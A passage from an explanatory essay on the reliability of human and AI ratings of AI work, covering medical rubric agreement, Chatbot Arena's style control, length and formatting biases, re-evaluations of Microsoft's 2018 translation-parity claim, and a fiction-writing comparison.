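As in the mental health study, no physician judged the same case twice, so the amount of random error is unknown and could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

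### Close agreement about suicide risk

A detailed rubric can produce much closer agreement, even about suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested VERA-MH, a safety benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health. Six licensed clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and people at various levels of suicide risk, and three clinicians judged each conversation. They filled in a form with 30 specific items, and their answers determined the ratings on five aspects of safety. Krippendorff's alpha was .77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating 74.7% of the time.

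Psychiatrists A and C disagreed about how much it matters when a chatbot fails to disclose that it is an AI. Under the rubric, clinicians must rate that failure "suboptimal but low potential for harm", even if they consider it serious or don't consider it a failure at all.

Other differences also made agreement more likely. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, got feedback after every 30 conversations, and saw chatbot behaviour that ranged from best practice to potentially very harmful. Their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The .77 shows that trained colleagues can apply these rules consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might want different rules.

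### What the criteria leave out

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench for questions that clinicians ask. OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations to 525 cases (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026, *MDIA*). About a third of the cases come from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, scored 48.1, and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. Physicians who wrote their own replies, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7.

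Surprisingly, physicians earned less than half of the points available on a rubric written by other physicians. Their replies may have been poor, or they may have left out details that earned points but that they considered unimportant. We can't tell which from the scores alone. A physician who read the replies as a whole might rank them differently.

Scores also depend on which AI model grades the answers. Cruz and Rey-Blanco work for a company that sells a medical AI system, and one version of it scored 61.7 when GPT-5.4 was the grader and 67.7 when Gemini 2.5 Pro was. That 6-point difference is larger than GPT-5.4's 4.4-point lead over the physicians, although a more lenient grader would presumably have raised the physicians' score too. Using a single AI grader removes disagreement between human graders from the score, but any bias in that model affects every result.

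Criteria can also miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took AI answers to questions from both versions of HealthBench and a third benchmark and inserted a single medical error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, leaving the rest unchanged. The scores often stayed the same, especially when the error was one the rubric's writers had not anticipated. For example, an additional, unsupported diagnosis loses no points if no criterion mentions it, although a physician asked for an overall opinion could object to it.

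The rubrics worked best when they specified which facts to check. In a separate experiment with pairs of correct and incorrect answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the fact-checking criteria from very specific rubrics. For the errors hardest to detect, the share of pairs in which both answers got the same score rose from 3.6% to 39%.

But clinicians may not agree on which errors matter. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed 69.2% of the time, barely more than the 68.4% expected if they had guessed at the same rate. However, the researchers had tried to insert only important errors, so there was little variation in importance for reviewers to detect.

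People can also disagree about which criteria belong in the rubric. In *Position* (2026), an AI model compared 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines, and people then checked the results. Of the 985 clinical criteria, guidelines supported 881, did not address 67, and contradicted 28. The problem therefore seems small where guidelines exist, but they contain little about how warm a reply should be or how often a chatbot should repeat that it is not a doctor.

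Test designers usually settle such disputes before any scoring begins. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), two independent clinicians ruled on the criteria that their colleagues disputed. This is sensible, but the disagreement then no longer appears in any reliability figure. None of these studies had two groups of clinicians write separate rubrics for the same conversations, as the two NeurIPS committees separately judged the same papers. Doing so would let researchers measure the disagreement by checking whether both rubrics rank the replies in the same order.

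## How length, fluency and formatting change ratings

Experts and chatbot users both tend to give higher ratings to longer and more fluent work. A longer memo often contains more analysis, and people who write clearly often think clearly, so this pattern alone is not evidence of bias. Raters are biased if they give work more credit for its length or polish than its content deserves. Only an experiment that changes the style while keeping the content the same, or a statistical analysis that approximates one, can show this.

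A correlation between length and marks is not enough to show that markers reward length. *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* (Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, 2007) found a correlation of roughly .6 in the essay section of the SAT, an American college admissions test. This is about twice the correlation between two readers' marks in the 1961 essay experiment. But the students had only 25 minutes, and those with more ideas and better English would have written more in that time. Markers who ignored length could have produced the same correlation.

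### Chatbot Arena's style control

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. By 2024 its ranking puzzled many users, because small models such as GPT-4o-mini did surprisingly well and Anthropic's Claude models did worse than people expected from using them. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, August 2024) introduced "style control", a way of estimating how the models would rank if their replies had the same length and formatting.

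The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes under this formula:

P(left reply wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_left − β_right))

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73% of the time.

Style control adds four measurements of each pair of replies: their difference in length, and their differences in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the measurement is:

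z = (left length − right length) / (left length + right length)

Dividing by the two replies' combined length makes the difference proportional. Li and colleagues count length in tokens, the words and parts of words that AI models process. Comparing a 40-token reply with a 20-token one gives a z of .33, while comparing 520 tokens with 500 gives .02, though both gaps are 20 tokens.

Each measurement then gets its own coefficient, γ, which the computer estimates from the votes together with the strengths:

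P(left reply wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Suppose two models are equally strong, but one usually writes 300 tokens where the other writes 200, and the coefficient for length is 1. Then z is .2, and the wordier model wins 55% of the votes. The ordinary formula would treat that as a .2 difference in strength. With style control, the .2 counts as an effect of length, and the two models get the same rating.

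The method can separate length from strength because a model's replies vary in length from one prompt to the next. The length coefficient rises if a model tends to win when its reply is unusually long compared with its opponent's and lose when it is unusually short. If each model's replies were always the same length, no calculation could separate voters' preference for the model from their preference for that length.

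After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

We can't tell from these results how much of the length effect was bias. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and point out that longer replies may also tend to be better. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write more and also be right more often. Style control would then remove some credit that the longer reply had earned. The ordinary ranking probably gives too much credit for length and the controlled ranking may give too little, so both are useful.

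### Style control since 2024

All the models in that first analysis are now obsolete, but the method is still used. The site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, included style control in a competing leaderboard, which it describes in *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

The right correction for style seems to depend on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the organizers noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when the models searched the web. They made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while they studied the difference. An estimate of how much chatbot users like length may therefore not hold for consultants reading strategy memos.

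Arena has also used the method to control for how positive a reply's tone is, though it warns that this analysis is observational too. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. It found that these voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. Correcting for these biases is less controversial than correcting for length, because neither has anything to do with the quality of the reply.

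Companies can also tune their models to appeal to a bias that voters share. In April 2025 the site's organizers said that a version of Llama 4 that Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly released version to the site and changed their own policies. Optimizing for preference can make a model more useful, but it also rewards features that win votes without improving the answers.

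### How often people choose the longer reply

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) provides more recent human figures. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of AI replies in seven languages. They judged which reply in each pair was more relevant, more natural, more truthful, safer and better overall, and wrote a reason for each choice. The table shows how often they favoured the longer reply on three of these criteria. The figures are adjusted for ties, apparently by counting each tie as half a vote, so 50% means no preference based on length.

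| Language | Overall quality | Relevance | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.7% | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| French | 78.0% | 78.8% | 47.7% |
| Urdu | 68.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| Yoruba | 63.9% | 57.6% | 61.6% |
| English | 60.9% | 58.6% | 50.1% |
| Spanish | 58.4% | 52.9% | 50.6% |
| Norwegian | 58.3% | 55.9% | 49.7% |

The average over all languages and all five criteria was 60.2%. The Hindi figures are weak evidence that Hindi readers are biased towards length, because the same five AI models answered every Hindi prompt and their replies differed greatly in length. GPT-4o-mini's replies averaged 298 words and the Mistral model's averaged 120, so annotators who liked GPT-4o-mini's replies for any reason would usually have chosen the longer one. Mikhailov and colleagues note that length and content vary together in their data.

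The differences between languages may also reflect differences between a few annotators. Fifteen annotators covered seven languages, and only one person judged each pair before someone else reviewed the submission. The annotators clearly differed in how they judged naturalness, declaring a tie in 95.1% of the French comparisons but only 2.5% of the Hindi ones. With one judgment per pair, we can't tell whether another Hindi speaker would have chosen the same replies.

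AI judges chose the longer reply 64.9% of the time on average, somewhat more often than people did. For overall quality, the gap between AI judges and people was close to zero when the two replies were within 25% of each other in length, and 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long. Replacing human raters with AI judges may therefore increase the effect of length on ratings.

### Changing one feature at a time

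An experiment can separate the effect of length from that of content by giving people two versions of the same reply. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It compared people's choices with those of preference models, AI systems that predict which reply people would prefer. Developers use these models to train and evaluate chatbots.

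For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. It then rewrote each answer to add more of the feature, and rewrote that version to remove the feature. Readers compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both. For length, the researchers told GPT-4o to make the answer longer but change nothing else.

For every feature except vagueness, the researchers recruited the readers online from the US and UK. Three people judged each pair and wrote a short reason for their choice, and the majority decided. The table compares these majorities with the choices of four reward models, which are preference models that score each reply. The last column is calculated from the published agreement rates, which leave out pairs without a majority for either version.

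| Feature added | People chose the version with more of it | Reward models chose it | All three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | 16% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 32% |
| Flattery | about 50% | about the same | 22% |
| List-like structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 42% |

People rejected the longer version twice as often as they chose it, and they rejected the version with jargon four times out of five. They were indifferent to flattery, whereas general-purpose AI models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time. The questions used to test vagueness were about language-processing research and required specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves. These three chose the vague version much less often than the reward models, which chose it about 61% of the time.

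Structure was the exception, because people chose the more structured version about as often as the reward models did, nearly nine times in ten. This may be partly because the instructions told participants to pay close attention to both content and formatting. In the published materials, the instruction for producing the less structured version is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a printing mistake, but if the researchers used that instruction, those pairs did not isolate structure.

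Individual readers agreed little about length, as the last column of the table shows. All three readers were unanimous in only 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing between two versions by coin toss would agree 25% of the time, but the figure here can be lower because readers could also call a pair a tie. As a group, readers leaned slightly against padding, but they hardly agreed about which answers were better without it.

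People prefer longer replies in ordinary comparisons but rejected them in this experiment, probably because longer replies usually contain more content, while the extra words here added little. Preferences for jargon reversed in a similar way. In the data used to train the reward models, when only one of two replies contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the experiment. Technical terms in ordinary replies may be a sign that the writer knows the subject, but readers see them as a nuisance when they are the only difference. People preferred structured replies in both settings, though by a smaller margin in the training data (65.5%).

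The experiment may also make people look more resistant than they would be in practice. Padding is easy to spot next to a shorter version of the same answer, and Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly note that isolating a feature may have made it more noticeable. An expert who compares an AI system's memo with a human's sees two different arguments, and may not notice that one is three times as long as it needs to be. The participants also had to justify their choices, which probably made them read more carefully than people who vote on a website.

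A smaller test of formatting found a much weaker human preference. For *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik prepared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the code that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. Two annotators chose the markdown version in 57% of their judgments on 30 pairs. Four of the five AI judges chose it for 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Soumik concludes that the AI preference is a bias rather than a response to better readability.

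However, with only 60 human judgments, the 57% has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points, so it is consistent with both no preference and a fairly strong one. The human figure for structure was also much higher in the larger experiment, which makes it hard to conclude that people don't care about layout. They probably like it when it helps them find things, and the answers in the two experiments may have differed in how much they needed formatting.

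### Complicated words and confident claims

Writers sometimes use long words to seem intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006) tested whether this works in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*. In the first of five experiments, he replaced words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms from a thesaurus. The more complicated the language was, the less willing readers were to admit the applicant.

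Replacing words mechanically can also make a text clumsy, and the readers might have been reacting to that. Two other experiments avoided this problem. In one, readers saw either a simple or a complicated published translation of the same passage by Descartes. In the other, Oppenheimer simplified a dissertation abstract by replacing its longest words with shorter ones. Both times, readers of the simpler version thought the author was more intelligent.

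The last two experiments changed only how the text looked. Readers rated an author as less intelligent when the text was in a hard-to-read font. This is clear evidence that easy-to-read text gets undeserved credit, since a font can't change an argument. But when the text was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner, readers rated the author as more intelligent. They seem to have noticed the cause and overcorrected for it.

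Raters can't easily make that correction for fluent AI prose, because it has no cue as obvious as faded ink. If an AI system writes a readable memo and a human expert writes a dense one, part of the difference in their ratings may come from ease of reading. The dense memo might still contain the better recommendation. But Oppenheimer's readers were mostly students judging short passages, so it is unknown how large the effect is for professionals reading long documents.

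Confident wording seems more dangerous than simple wording because it can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed AI models to sound authoritative and persuasive in some replies and cautious and uncertain in others. Paid crowdworkers then rated the replies and marked errors such as false statements and contradictions.

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed factual errors that more expert annotators caught, and missed more of them when the reply was assertive. The crowdworkers' overall quality ratings also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. They also found preliminary evidence that training models on human ratings makes their replies more assertive. If so, the training would make errors harder for later raters to notice.

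If a confident tone also affects how raters score accuracy, scoring style and accuracy separately won't remove its influence. Separate scores could in principle work if raters only added a few points for a pleasant style, because readers could then ignore the style score. The problem in the consultants' experiment had an answer key that could reveal an effect on accuracy scores, but most strategy memos don't have one.

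### Whether experts are harder to sway

There is little evidence that style impresses experts less than lay raters, mainly because none of these experiments gave both groups the same altered work and compared how much their ratings changed. The expectation still seems reasonable, since experts know what a good answer contains and can recognize meaningless jargon.

In Hosking and colleagues' study, the experts caught more errors than the crowdworkers. But the researchers judged the crowdworkers against the experts' verdicts, so the study could not measure how many errors the experts missed. The experts may also have had more time and a stronger motive to check facts, and crowdworkers might have done better under the same conditions.

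Three specialist researchers judged vague answers for Bharadwaj and colleagues, and all three agreed on 57% of the pairs, a higher rate than lay readers reached for any other feature. But the specialists had designed the experiment and knew it was about vagueness. Vagueness in an answer to a technical question may also be easier to recognize than padding in an answer about exercise. The results are consistent with experts being harder to sway, but the experiment did not test this.

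In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI judges to compare AI-written answers that contained deliberate flaws. Overall, the judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This is worrying because raters should usually treat a false claim as worse than a grammatical mistake. The overall result may hide differences between groups, so it doesn't show that experts are as easily misled as other judges.

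Experts and lay readers have also judged translations and fiction differently, but whole texts differ in many ways at once, so those comparisons can't isolate the effect of style. The best guess for now is that empty content doesn't sway experts in their own field when they have time to check it. It is much less certain that they are unaffected by fluency and layout, because these change how easy a text is to read, and knowing tax law or logistics does not obviously make a rater less sensitive to that.

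### Style as part of quality

A good reply to much of this evidence is that clarity and layout are part of the job in professional work. A client who has ten minutes before a meeting needs to find the recommendation, the reasons for it and what it would cost. A memo that buries this information is worse than one that puts it in a short table, even if both contain the same facts. An employer would probably send back a badly formatted slide deck. OpenAI's GDPval has raters judge complete documents for this reason, and its results differ by file format.

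On this view, some of the preferences described above are not biases. People who choose a list over a dense paragraph may be choosing the version that is easier to use. Oppenheimer's readers were right to prefer plain words, although they were wrong to infer so much about the author's intelligence. Statistical corrections that remove every effect of style would then make ratings less valid, because they would remove something clients care about.

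Higher ratings are justified for features that help the reader, but whether a feature helps has to be tested. Researchers could give people either a structured or an unstructured version of a memo and measure how long they take to find the main recommendation, or how many questions about the memo they answer correctly. If readers do better with the structured memo, its higher ratings are at least partly deserved. If they don't, raters are rewarding its appearance. None of the experiments on length or formatting described here measured whether readers could use the text more effectively.

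The reply is much weaker for features that change how raters see the content. Confidence is useful in a memo when the evidence justifies it, but it should not make a false statement harder to spot. Length is an awkward case because a rater is paid to read a memo once, while in an organization a long memo takes time from everyone who receives it. Raters who reward thoroughness may therefore prefer a longer document than the organization would want.

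Scoring each quality separately, as the NeurIPS chairs proposed for peer review, would help show whether an AI system leads because of its analysis or its slides. It would not fully separate the two, because presentation can influence the accuracy score too. A stricter method is to have an editor give the human and AI work the same format and about the same length, then compare ratings of the edited versions with ratings of the originals. If the editing did not damage the content, the change in the AI's lead would show how much of it depended on presentation.

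### A small preference shared by a thousand raters

A small preference shared by raters can decide a comparison between two good pieces of work. Suppose a human and an AI system write equally good memos, but the AI's is longer, and every rater's liking for length adds 0.3 points to its score on a ten-point scale. Raters also differ for other reasons, so the AI memo's lead varies from rater to rater, with a mean of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 2 points.

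With n independent raters, the standard error of the average lead is 2 / √n. The lead itself stays where it is:

| Raters | Expected lead of the longer memo | Standard error | Chance that the longer memo wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.00 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.06 | more than 99.99% |

The two memos are equally good, so each should have a 50% chance of winning a fair comparison. One rater comes close to 50% only because the noise hides the preference.

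The larger panel can even be worse at finding the better memo. Suppose the human's shorter memo is better by 0.2 points. The AI's memo still leads by 0.1 points on average, because the raters' preference for length is larger than the difference in quality. One rater picks the wrong memo 52% of the time, ten raters 56%, and a thousand raters 94%.

Raters' preference for longer memos also skews win rates. If a thousand raters each compare a different pair of equally good memos, one by an AI and one by a human expert, and the AI's memo is always longer, the AI will win about 56% of the comparisons, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This would look like a small but statistically significant lead over human experts, and another thousand raters with the same preference would produce about the same result.

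A large panel can help measure the preference itself. If the thousand raters compared two versions of one memo that differed only in length, researchers could estimate the 0.3 points to within about 0.12. The difference in length would need to be realistic, however. If researchers padded the memo, raters might notice and mark it down, as the readers in the 2025 experiment did, and researchers would learn little about the longer memos that AI systems actually write.

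## How the choice of raters changed claims about translation and fiction

Adding more raters does not remove a preference they share, but a different kind of rater may not have it. The best-documented example is in machine translation, where in 2018 a well-known claim that AI had matched professional translators failed when other researchers changed the raters, the texts and the amount of context.

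### Microsoft's claim of parity

The claim came from a Microsoft paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), which compared the company's system with professional translators. The texts were news items from a 2017 test set from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs an annual competition for translation systems.

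The raters were bilingual crowd workers, 15 in each round. They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, without the rest of the article. They used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters, and adjusted the scores for each rater's harshness.

Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for the machine and those for the human translators. They used a rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to be higher than another. In the main result, the best system averaged 69.0 and the human translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 scores for each. The difference was not significant, so the system met this definition of parity.

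The definition makes parity easier to claim when raters are careless or the sample is small, because any real difference is then harder to detect. An equivalence test avoids this problem. Researchers decide in advance on the largest gap that would not matter, then have to show that the actual gap is smaller.

Microsoft's main result also came from a single sample of sentences, which the crowd workers rated three times. On three other samples, the human translation scored higher than the best system, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points, though none of these gaps was significant alone. A rough calculation that pools the three samples and treats every score as independent gives a human lead of about 0.07 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.03, which is just past the usual threshold for significance. Hassan and colleagues chose not to pool different samples because that might have distorted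 the adjustment for raters' harshness.

### Professional raters and whole articles

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare the same machine and human translations without knowing which was which. Some judged accuracy against the Chinese source, while others judged fluency from the English alone. Each rater judged some single sentences and some whole articles.

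| What raters judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Using professional raters was not enough to overturn Microsoft's result. They slightly preferred the machine translation when judging the accuracy of single sentences, but the difference was not significant. They significantly preferred the human translation when judging whole articles. They also preferred it for fluency, even in single sentences, but Microsoft had not asked its raters about fluency.

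Raters need context because some errors can't be detected from a single sentence. In one article, the human translator always called a new app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car" and "WeChat mobile". A rater who sees only one sentence may find the name odd but can't tell that it is inconsistent.

Leaving out ties, raters judged the human translation more accurate in 45.5% of sentence comparisons and 58.4% of article comparisons. A change that large would be unlikely by chance if all the judgments were independent (p is about .01). But only four raters judged accuracy, and they agreed weakly, with kappas between .13 and .32 across the experiment.

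### Texts that were easier for the machine

Half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test were originally written in English. WMT's organizers had translated them into Chinese so they could use the same test set in both directions. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, suspected that these sentences were easier for a machine, because translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. The sentences first written in Chinese had about 13% more varied vocabulary.

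Toral and colleagues reanalyzed the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers. The human translation led by about 5 points out of 100 on sentences first written in Chinese, but the lead disappeared on sentences first written in English. The crowd workers had seen a difference, but the choice of texts had hidden it. This is the cleanest of the re-evaluations because the raters, the scale and the translations all stayed the same. The evidence is not overwhelming, however. The human lead was statistically significant when Toral and colleagues analyzed only the sentences of Chinese origin, but that lead just missed significance (p = .06) in the analysis of all the sentences.

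Toral and colleagues also collected new rankings from two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology, who could see the sentences before and after each one. On text of Chinese origin, the professionals ranked the human translation clearly above Microsoft's. The researchers also favored the human translation, but their margin was about a third as large and not statistically significant. Agreement (kappa) was .25 between the professionals and .13 among the researchers.

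Expertise may not be the only reason for that gap. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker. Läubli and colleagues suggest that people may judge a literal translation more favorably when its source is in their first language. With only two professionals, it is also unclear how far the result would hold for others.

### Which human translation to compare with

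The results also depend on which human translator the machine is compared with. For *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) ordered a second professional translation from another company, which edited it heavily for fluency. Professional raters then judged whole articles for accuracy. They preferred this translation 50.0% of the time and the machine's 41.0% of the time, but the difference was not significant.

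In the same experiment, raters preferred the first human translation to the second by 64.0% to 27.0%, a wider margin than the first translation's lead over the machine's (52.0% to 37.0%). The second translation was no more accurate than the first, because its editors had dropped some of the content to make it read well. In a blind check of 150 sentences, one of the researchers found at least one error in 81 sentences of the first human translation, 103 of the second and 118 of the machine's.

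A system can therefore appear to reach parity because the professional translator it is compared with did a poor job, even if the raters are experts and see whole articles. In Microsoft's own data, WMT's original human translation also scored poorly, at 62.1, well below both the machine translation and the human translation that Microsoft had commissioned.

### Crowd workers and professionals on the same scale

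Google researchers later made a larger comparison of raters, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), using ten translations of each of two test sets from WMT's 2020 competition. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the translations on the same 0–6 scale. A separate group of professionals marked every error, usually with 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. The table gives some of the Chinese-to-English results, with each translation's rank among the ten in brackets.

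| Translation | Crowd workers' score | Professionals' score | Professionals' error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) | 3.43 (1st) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) | 3.62 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans, the professionals' favourite machine | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) | 5.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP, the crowd workers' favourite machine | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) | 5.34 (7th) |

The crowd workers hardly distinguished between the translations, and differences of a few hundredths of a point could easily be due to chance. The professionals rated both human translations well above every machine translation. In WMT's official results, the one human translation that raters scored came last of nine. But WMT's raters compared each translation with another human translation instead of with the Chinese original, so the official ranking differs from the professionals' ranking in method as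 well as in raters.

Crowd workers did better with English to German, where they, like the professionals, ranked human translations first and second. They ranked a third human translation fifth, while the professionals ranked it third. Linguists had written that translation by rewording an existing one as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers share a bias toward literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

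Professionals' ratings are noisy too. For Chinese to English, the harshest of the six professionals who marked errors gave an average of 6.27 error points, and the most lenient gave 3.50. Each rated all ten translations of the same documents, so their harshness affected every translation about equally. Even so, Freitag and colleagues estimate that a study would need about 950 ratings per system for English to German, and 3,700 for Chinese to English, to come close to their full ranking.

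It is reasonable to trust the professionals more here, because a translation can largely be checked against its source text, including whether an event was a "Python Cultural Festival", as Microsoft's system once called it. The professionals' preferences also fit the counts of wrong words, missing words and mistranslated names.

### How translation is rated now

All these systems are long out of date, and WMT has changed its methods. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators marked errors in translations of whole documents. Every text was originally written in the source language, and the organizers picked difficult texts when they had enough to choose from.

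Under these stricter conditions, human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one AI system did better than the human translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since replaced by newer models, was the best system overall. The methods that undermined the 2018 claim now support a stronger claim for many language pairs, although the result depends on the quality of the commissioned human translations.

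Experts' ratings also corrected an automatic ranking. Software that scores translations had put the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first in all but one language pair, but the experts placed it well below the best systems.

For its 2026 competition, WMT (2026) planned to have people rate translations contrastively. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes one such method, in which raters judge several translations at once. WMT says any reference translations for 2026 will be machine output that people have edited or software has selected. Such references can't show how AI compares with a professional who translates from scratch.

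### Trained writers and general readers

Raters of fiction have no source text they can check to settle a disagreement. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested how much the choice of readers affects judgments of fiction. Twenty-eight writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The writers and models received the same instructions, including 20 samples of the work of the author they were imitating.

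The researchers then further trained, or fine-tuned, GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The fine-tuned models wrote new passages to compete with the same writers' work.

Raters saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the one they thought was better written or, in a separate task, closer to the author's style. Each pair went to three of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and to 19 to 21 college-educated readers recruited online from the US and UK.

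| Readers and question | AI win rate, instructions only | Kappa | AI win rate, fine-tuned | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | .58 | 74% | .54 |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | .41 | 58% | .67 |
| General readers, style | 51% | .10 | 80% | .26 |
| General readers, quality | 57% | .08 | 70% | .12 |

The win rates before fine-tuning are calculated from the published odds ratios, which can make the AI's advantage look larger than it is. Each ratio divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's, and because the human's odds are the inverse of the AI's, this squares the AI's odds. For style among trained writers after fine-tuning, the published odds ratio is 8.16, but the AI's win rate is 74%, or fewer than three wins for every loss.

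Before fine-tuning, the trained writers rated the human passages higher on quality and agreed with each other moderately well, while general readers preferred the AI passages in the same pairs. Agreement within a group shows that another member of that group would probably give similar ratings, but it is little evidence of how a different group would rate the same work.

General readers' overall preference can be reliable even when they agree little with each other. If we treat kappa as a single-rater reliability, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of .62 for the average of 19 general readers on quality before fine-tuning and .68 for the average of three trained writers, so the larger panel makes up for most of the noise. A group can also have a clear overall preference while its members disagree about particular pairs, as general readers did after fine-tuning.

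The mix of readers can determine whether the AI wins. Before fine-tuning, the AI wins about 53% of the pooled quality judgments, because general readers outnumber trained writers by 19 to 3. It wins about 42% if the two groups are given equal weight. The finding that fine-tuned AI won on quality for 28 of 30 authors also pools both groups, so it has the same issue.

After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, general readers by a wider margin, perhaps partly because the new passages no longer sounded like AI. An AI detector flagged 97% of the earlier passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and trained writers had been less likely to choose passages with high detection scores. They may have disliked the prose itself, since clichés explained part of the effect, but they may also have marked passages down because they recognized AI writing. The experiment can't fully separate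 these explanations.

The trained writers are also an unusual group of experts because they wrote the passages that competed with the AI's. Their similar training may have given them tastes that editors or critics would not share.

### When lay readers are the right raters

The case for lay raters is strongest when the work is meant for them, because a reader's enjoyment of a novel isn't an error that a trained writer can correct. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that general readers are closer to the book-buying public, which matters for their legal question of whether AI-written books could take sales from human authors. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. A small panel of writers who mostly agree could predict sales less well than a large panel of ordinary readers who often disagree.

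That argument has limits even for fiction. Readers judged passages of at most 450 words, and a style they liked at that length may become tiresome over a whole book. People buying a book would also know more about it than these readers knew about the passages, perhaps including that an AI wrote it.

The argument is weaker when the audience can't check something it depends on. Readers of translated news are also the intended audience, and they can judge whether the English is clear. But they need the translation because they can't read the Chinese, so they won't notice a fluent sentence that gets the facts wrong.

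The quality of a strategy memo depends on both its usefulness to the client and its accuracy. The client is the best judge of whether the memo is clear and answers the question, but may have hired the analyst because nobody in the company could check the tax advice. Professional raters, such as those in OpenAI's GDPval, may be better at finding errors in the advice and worse at predicting what the client will find useful. A study could ask clients about usefulness and specialists about accuracy, and report the two results separately.

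## OpenAI's GDPval: professionals comparing AI and human work

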